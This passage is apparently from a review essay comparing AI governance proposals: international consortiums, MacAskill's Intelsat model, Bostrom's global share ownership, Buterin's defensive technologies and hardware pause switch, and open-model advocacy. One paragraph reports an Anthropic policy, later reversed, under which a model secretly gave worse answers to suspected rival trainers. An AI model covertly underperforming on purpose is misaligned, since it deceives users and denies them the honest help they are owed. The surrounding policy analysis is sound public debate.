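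*Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and pairs it with a worldwide cap on computing power. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), by Miotti, one of MAGIC's inventors, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The MAGIC paper had described its aim as "careful stewardship" rather than absolute prohibition, though the effect on developers outside the consortium would have been almost the same.

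People have since applied the label to projects with other purposes. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) used the label in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, which urged scientists to organize their own response.

### Brundage's plan

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants something between the European laboratory and MAGIC. His late 2024 post, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian project in which companies and countries pool their resources. The project would start small and would not initially require a ban on competitors, but over time it would become the leading developer of advanced AI.

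He first argues from fairness that because superhuman AI could harm anyone on Earth, everyone deserves a share of the benefits, and the developer should answer to humanity rather than to shareholders or one country's citizens. This is a good argument for shared control and gains but a weaker one for joint training, since a treaty could in principle tax several developers and compensate everyone else.

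He next argues for pooling talent. The best cybersecurity engineer in the field can currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. Pooling would fix that, but even Hausenloy and colleagues, who favor full centralization, concede that many research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety.

Brundage's third argument is that a project far ahead of everyone else can slow down without being overtaken. Small rivals would also have less reason to neglect safety, because they couldn't catch up even if they ignored it completely.

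Brundage calls his sequence "The 5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels on three scales for security, safety and capability. Security comes first because thieves would otherwise steal whatever the project built. He says today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure. Governments would push chip makers to build in protections that individual customers lack the bargaining power to demand. The members would also build large secure sites together. After this step, removing a model's weights would require a visible decision involving many people.

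The next stage would focus on safety. Companies would attack each other's models to find faults, agree on one set of rules for training more capable systems, and ask the public how much risk to accept, such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is tolerable in exchange for the next level of capability. The members would wait until this was done before combining their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human level, which Brundage considers the most dangerous step. Finally, the project would share the benefits through remote access, weaker versions in secure data centres and perhaps some open-weight models.

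This sequence has a gap, because Brundage doesn't ask companies to stop improving their models during the first two steps. They would be doing the safety work while still racing, and would have a clear enough lead to slow down only once they pooled their capabilities. He would allow a pause then if safety fell behind, but its length would depend on how close outside competitors were to catching up.

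One proposal for getting companies and countries to join is to start with small reciprocal steps. One company contributes 1 per cent of its computing power, another matches it, the first raises its share to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also make promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. This is a sensible way to build trust when the parties can see what the others contribute, but it works less well if one of them is hiding a rival project.

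Brundage knows that a badly designed project would concentrate power, so he wants to separate where the AI is located from who decides what it does. High-stakes decisions would need broad consent, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, so that a member with a secret project of its own couldn't use its vote to stall. But the country that hosts the data centres could ignore a vote. Brundage also leaves the question of military uses open, and says he "ran out of steam" before working out how companies would sell the results.

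### Votes, shares and kill switches

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use the satellite organization Intelsat as their model because they expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite network. A private American company, COMSAT, managed it and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network covered the world in time for the moon landing in 1969.

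Intelsat allocated votes according to each country's use of the system, at first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60 per cent and could not fall below 50.5 per cent under the interim agreements. Important decisions required 12.5 points beyond the American share, so the United States needed some European support. On a few matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped after 60 days to 8.5 points, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so Europe on its own could only delay those decisions.

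MacAskill's version for AGI ties votes to investment instead. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he would give 52 per cent of the equity to the United States and a combined 15 per cent to eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the project would sell the rest. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

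With 52 per cent of the votes, America could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. All nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass the vote. But MacAskill's proposal lets companies buy equity without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale and only the remaining 77 per cent counted, America's share of the votes would rise to 67.5 per cent, and the rule about founders would be the only formal check on it.

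MacAskill proposes safeguards besides votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These protect better than a charter because they would still work if an American president ignored it. But the weights have to be usable somewhere for the AI to run, and a government that controlled half the data centres might be able to copy them there. MacAskill qualifies his proposal with "if technically feasible".

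The United States might join a consortium even if it could build AGI alone. In the 1960s it had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but it chose to work with other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and didn't want AT&T, the telephone company, to build a monopoly that ignored poor countries. MacAskill thinks an AGI consortium would bring the United States money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also use threats to persuade it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and the Dutch government could withhold them or let China buy them.

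MacAskill adds that the threats needn't be very credible, since America would give up so little. Such small concessions make the plan more feasible but less useful as a restraint on America. America might also have little reason to renegotiate later. It accepted a 40 per cent cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973, having expected its technical lead to shrink, but MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that an AGI lead might grow instead.

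They take no position on whether to centralize. In the later note, MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, while his colleagues Davidson and Hadshar had tentatively opposed a single western one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as unfinished and says the group doesn't plan to pursue it further.

### Hassabis and the middle powers

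The idea drew more attention at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He replied "I think so", and added that it had always been his dream to "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as AGI approached. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis's answer depended on the other companies agreeing, and getting that agreement is the hard part.

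*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers", countries other than the two AI superpowers, pool their computing power, talent and data. It argues that such a group could build competitive frontier models. The paper came out in November 2025 and has 29 authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The South Korean university KAIST (2026), one of many institutions involved, later announced the plan.

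Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for everyone else. A consortium of every country except the United States and China would therefore have about 10 per cent, less than a seventh of America's share. American companies divide their 75 per cent among competing projects, so the gap with any one of them would be smaller. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious and concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole industry and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient.

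The blueprint would reduce dependence on foreign AI but, like the European laboratory, would not centralize AI development. It could still matter to MacAskill's plan, because he lists an "Airbus for AGI", a rival programme run by the allies, among the threats that might persuade the US government to share control.

### Speed, secrecy and incentives

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that governments could set up a consortium in time. The best reply is the satellite consortium Intelsat, whose founders signed just two years after Congress passed the necessary law because they kept the group small and postponed their worst disagreements. But the network took another five years to cover the world, even though governments already controlled much of the satellite technology, including every rocket. With AI, they would also have to bring in private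 companies. Brundage acknowledges that a consortium could become an ineffective bureaucracy and wants a plan for winding the project down if that happens.

Security is a harder problem, because an AGI project, unlike CERN, would need to keep its results from spies. Bostrom asks how it could do so with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but allow few people into the research. Those scientists would work in separate compartments under constant vetting, and could go to prison for leaks. MacAskill would begin with the Five Eyes, the English-speaking allies who already share intelligence. Both answers are reasonable, but they shrink the group that can see what the project is doing, and the other members would have to trust what that group tells them.

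The incentives of the two leading states look like the biggest obstacle. Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that America and China would both close their own efforts in favour of a joint one. Brundage says the project can't put off the question of China for long. He hopes that openness about most of its work would help, though he would guard the weights and probably some of the training methods. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier. But the terms that might attract America are poor for China. Ten per cent of the equity is set aside for countries that stop frontier training, half split equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the total. It could buy more, but America would keep its majority.

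### Inspectors before laboratories

Governments could agree to inspect AI developers before trying to merge them. The inspections would follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Member countries would keep their own companies and accept common limits, a much smaller concession than handing over their best laboratories.

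Nuclear history gives this order some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and the IAEA was founded in 1957 with a narrower role. Brundage admits that his plan resembles Baruch's and might fail the same way, but he sees two advantages for AI, which began in companies rather than armies and has a supply chain that is easier to control.

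Hausenloy and colleagues object that testing a finished model comes too late, since a system might become dangerous during training. This is a good objection to testing alone, but inspectors could also visit data centres and count chips before training began. MAGIC would itself need such checks to enforce its ban. Bostrom expects even an inspection agency to take years or decades and then struggle with enforcement. But any consortium that forbids outside training needs inspectors as well as a laboratory, so it could hardly be faster.

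### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom proposes that regulated companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He prefers this "open global investment" to a Manhattan Project or a CERN because it relies on existing property law, needs little public money and gives powerful people abroad a stake in its success. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, a government might license only that company and force the others to merge, which would centralize AI as much as a national project would.

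Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than nationalization, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, owned equal parts of a US project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, which is slightly more equal.

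That estimate is an informed guess, scaled up from a Gini coefficient of 0.889 for all wealth. It also covers shares in general, whereas founders and early investors hold much of the leading AI companies. And the Gini coefficient is a poor measure of concentration at the very top. In the imaginary American project, the 1 per cent of humanity with the largest stakes would own 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24 per cent, of the project. The richest 1 per cent already own almost half of the world's wealth, and stocks are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. For anyone worried about a small group taking control, the national project looks better on this measure, at least while it stays democratic.

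Votes could be far more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. Someone who held a thousandth of the company in founders' shares, while everyone else held ordinary ones, would have half the votes. He calls the numbers illustrative and would like votes to be widely spread too. On the forum version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader complained that the plan seems to legitimize extra influence for founders and early investors.

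Foreign shareholders would also need the host government to respect their shares. Bostrom acknowledges that any government would be tempted to seize a hugely profitable AGI company. As safeguards, he suggests treaties, data centres abroad and kill switches that a group of foreign countries could operate together. Even if the US government left the shares alone, it could stop their owners from using the company's AI, as it did to foreigners in June 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's models. Foreign shareholders might collect dividends even after the company's AI had left their own countries defenceless.

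In 2019 Bostrom asked what civilization would need if some inventions were devastating by default, and he saw a reason for global governance strong enough to overrule states. His 2025 paper doesn't cite that one. It addresses the different problem of who should own AGI companies in the years before superintelligence, given what governments might accept. He still says he would favour wise cooperation by all of humanity if it were available, and he leaves room for treaties and bans on rival projects. But wide share ownership wouldn't stop a terrorist with a stolen model, or a state that preferred to build its own. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the power to stop them would have to come from the international agreements that Bostrom treats as optional additions.

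## The case for spreading AI and its defences widely

National projects and consortiums would both put a few people in charge of the most capable AI, and some writers think that is the main danger. These writers disagree about what to spread. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, mainly wants to spread defences, such as clean air and secure software, and he doubts that a world of rival superintelligences would be stable. Open-source advocates want to spread the AI itself. Either could happen without the other. For example, governments could put air filters in every school while still restricting access to the best models.

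### Buterin's defences

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) welcomes most new technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking alone won't find the right direction. He objects to giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Dictators used to need many willing soldiers and officials, and couldn't watch everyone. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar technology would let a five-person board rule a country.

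Vitalik Buterin's programme, d/acc, would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. He thinks these technologies also protect freedom. Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest of them rules, or to accept a protector who never gives up power.

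In biology, Buterin wants better ventilation, cheap tests, and vaccines that medical facilities anywhere could make from open instructions. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and it dies out because about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their pocket air tester beeps and stay at home when infected.

Whether this would work depends on the virus. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others, filtering halves that number, and the 60 per cent who cooperate don't spread the disease. The number falls to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. With a virus as contagious as measles, where each case can infect about 15 people, the number falls only to 3. To shrink that outbreak, the filters would have to stop more than 83 per cent of transmission. Someone designing a weapon would choose the more contagious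 virus.

In computer security, Buterin points to protected chips inside phones and to browsers that keep websites away from the user's files. To defend against false information, he likes Community Notes, a system on X that adds corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them. Anyone can use such tools without permission, but they still need funding. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that markets tend to supply too little safety, and that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created.

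Buterin has two answers. He has worked on ways for large groups to fund useful open projects without a central planner. He would also make the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Liability needs courts, so d/acc still relies on some central authority, but a court that awards damages has far less power than a body with a monopoly on AGI.

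Bostrom replies that defence may stay weaker than attack, however much people invest in it. Air filters, for example, would not stop a nuclear bomb made from glass and a battery. Nielsen has a similar worry about "recipes for ruin", easy ways to destroy civilization that nobody has discovered yet. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he thinks the only safeguard may be to avoid discovering them, and d/acc has no method for that. Still, every defence that works leaves fewer threats for Bostrom's police and world government to handle.

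### Monopoly or delay

Buterin ran nine informal polls asking whether people would rather let one monopolist have advanced AI ten years before everyone else or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran them on three platforms, and the monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. He concluded that people don't trust any particular institution with the power that a consortium such as MAGIC would have.

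The polls are weak evidence for that claim. As Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their opposition to central control is unsurprising. Buterin thinks the agreement among the polls makes up for their small size, but nine polls of similar audiences repeat the same bias. The question also left out the existing arrangement, in which several companies compete, and its premise was that the technology was too dangerous for general release. At most, the polls show that his followers preferred delay to monopoly. That result is as awkward for people who want to accelerate technology as for those who want a consortium. Buterin himself went on to ask whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing.

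Buterin doesn't trust competition to solve the problem either. The share of Ethereum's leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to under 45, but only because developers worked hard to stop any one program from dominating the network. With superintelligence, he expects the strongest AI to pull ahead quickly, after which nothing could restore the balance. In the long term, he hopes to merge people with AI, starting with devices that connect brains to computers. This might take decades, and he later admitted that the most compelling criticism of d/acc was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years.

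### The pause button

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shut it down unless three international bodies, including at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing them all. Consumer computers would be exempt.

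The length of the delay depends on how fast developers learn to do more with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers would make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power in about 15 months and a 99 per cent cut in about 31. Recovery would probably take longer, because developers need computers to test new algorithms. Buterin's one or two years therefore seem realistic, but he calls the switch a stopgap. He expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will do about five years later.

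The switch would be a central power, though a narrow one. The three bodies couldn't use the AI or favour one company or army over another. But any of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a government that controlled one of the bodies could demand concessions every week. A body could also refuse by mistake. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in ten years would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). Letting any two of the three approve would make mistaken shutdowns much rarer, but then two captured bodies could keep the machines running through an emergency.

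Chip makers would also have power. A state with its own factories could leave the switch out of chips for its army, and chips already in use wouldn't have it. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would have to include military data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a switch built into many blocks on a chip, each of which generates its own random number and needs a matching licence. Old licences therefore wouldn't work, but the issuer could still approve some chips and refuse others. Buterin's shared signatures would prevent that.

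Coinlive reported one user's objection that the pause was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is hard. That's fair, but much of d/acc's appeal is that it requires so little from governments, and the pause requires the great powers to agree. He still prefers the pause to Aschenbrenner's plan, which he thinks might combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. He would limit everyone equally instead of having one side win first and then limit the rest.

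Late in 2026 Buterin moved closer to the open-source camp. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his criticism of "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would first gain a lead over less trusted developers, then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that these laboratories might start to mistrust each other, and he called for split model weights and broader access to open-weight models. A few days later, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) described a new essay in which he also backed international oversight.

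### Open models and public laboratories

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard objects to licensing AI developers. Licensing doesn't centralize AI in the strict sense, but he expects it to concentrate power anyway. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they could for a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff still have the full model and can adapt it to any purpose. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants to compete with them will try to train a model, steal one or get a job that gives them access to one, and the best AI will end up with the richest or least scrupulous people.

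Howard also thinks enforcement would fail, since weights are easy to copy and volunteers could train models together on gaming computers over the internet. To stop them, governments would have to watch everyone's computers. He would rather regulate what people do with AI and secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers.

Parts of this have aged badly. He estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which many companies could afford, but by 2026 the cost had reached billions. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, which now looks much too low. He also claimed that developing a model is harmless because only its use can do harm. But developers use their models long before they release them, and Hausenloy and colleagues worry about this period.

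His point about unequal access looks stronger than it did in 2023. The forum post *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the labs' best internal ones. If AI speeds up research at an increasing rate, even that short a lag could matter a great deal. The post suggests the insiders' advantage might grow from twofold to sixtyfold.

In June 2026 Howard proposed a rule for labs that say they want to slow down AI's improvement of itself. As Willison (2026) quotes him, the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else should have access to it. Rivals could then use the top model to build a better one, so the frontier could keep advancing, although Howard says it would stop "by definition". The new leader would have to stop while the others caught up. This would keep the labs close together, which suits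 Howard, who adds that he doesn't want a slowdown, but not Aschenbrenner, who wants one project to be far enough ahead to be able to pause.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Howard does. In the summer of 2026, his *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* criticized an Anthropic policy that allowed its model to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after protests, but Konwinski thought the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He wants a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private lab.

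He says safety comes from error correction, as in aviation and medicine, where many people could find mistakes in the open. But much of what we know about aviation safety came from crashes, and an AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Regulators also still have to approve new aircraft and medicines, and the commons would likewise need someone to decide who could use its computers and what to publish. Konwinski admits the commons wouldn't match the biggest labs' budgets, though he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs had overlooked. In practice, the commons would look much like the European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed.

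Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a "safety conscious" lab or the AI itself. He compares AI with the huge IBM computers of the 1960s, which hobbyists hoped to replace with small, cheap machines, but admits that the comparison breaks down because AI is getting bigger and more expensive. He worries that concentrated power may be the default, but thinks people can still choose otherwise. He notes that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, but Americans later decided that the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it.

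Barak argues that centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future, much as violent revolutions often produce authoritarian regimes. His argument gives reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's promise that companies could return to civilian work after the emergency. Barak wants to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but he doesn't say how.

In a footnote replying to the open-source camp, Aschenbrenner argues that publishing superintelligence would hand it to rival states and terrorists, and that the cost of building it would leave only a few developers anyway. The second claim fits Konwinski's figures on training costs, but it leaves part of Howard's point unanswered. Many more people could run a downloaded frontier model than could build one, and even three developers can check each other in ways that a single developer can't. The first claim is more serious, because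 nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want AI to spread widely but warn that this makes theft, sabotage and misuse more likely, so they want public funding for hardware that makes its spread safer.

### Whether exclusive control could last

In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by some months. The leading closed labs also have stronger unreleased models, so a rival who relied on downloaded models would be further behind than public comparisons suggest.

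Even so, competition already limits what the leaders can charge. In May, Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) put the price of MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says that models stop being frontier models a few months after their release and then earn much less. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. A national project that kept its best models to itself would lose most of its potential customers, and taxpayers would have to make up the lost revenue.

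The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 370,000-fold in five years, which lends some support to Buterin's rule about supercomputers and laptops. But Epoch measured the cost of running a model on a test, which excludes the much larger cost of training a new one.

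Howard would see the falling cost as confirmation that exclusive control can't last, so society should equip its defenders. Someone who accepts Bostrom's hypothesis could conclude from the same figure that a central authority has only a few years to prepare before thousands of people can afford today's most dangerous capability. Both readings fit the data, and choosing between them requires knowing whether the defences could be ready in time.

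In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in AI. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than ten times Juijn and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4. Progress through better algorithms makes it harder to control AI by capping computing power, as Hausenloy and colleagues hope to do. It also weakens a centralized project that owns most of the world's chips but can't stop its researchers from taking their ideas elsewhere.

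But if the lead consists mainly of ideas known to a few hundred people, Aschenbrenner's secure site would protect the most important part of it. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whoever controlled the chips could still slow everyone else's search for better algorithms, which strengthens the case for both a single project and Buterin's pause.

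A recent discovery in cryptography gives some support to both sides. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and kept their methods secret. Two days earlier, as governments and companies urged a rapid move to newer encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models lacked a large lead.

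The lead gave defenders an early warning that they might not have had if everyone could download the best models. But two competing companies made the discovery separately, so the warning didn't require a single project, and neither company could have counted on keeping the discovery to itself. The remedy is also close to what Buterin recommends, since everyone who runs a vulnerable system has to install better encryption. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they plan to finish their own switch to better encryption in the first half of 2027. Slower organizations may still be exposed when open-weight models catch up.
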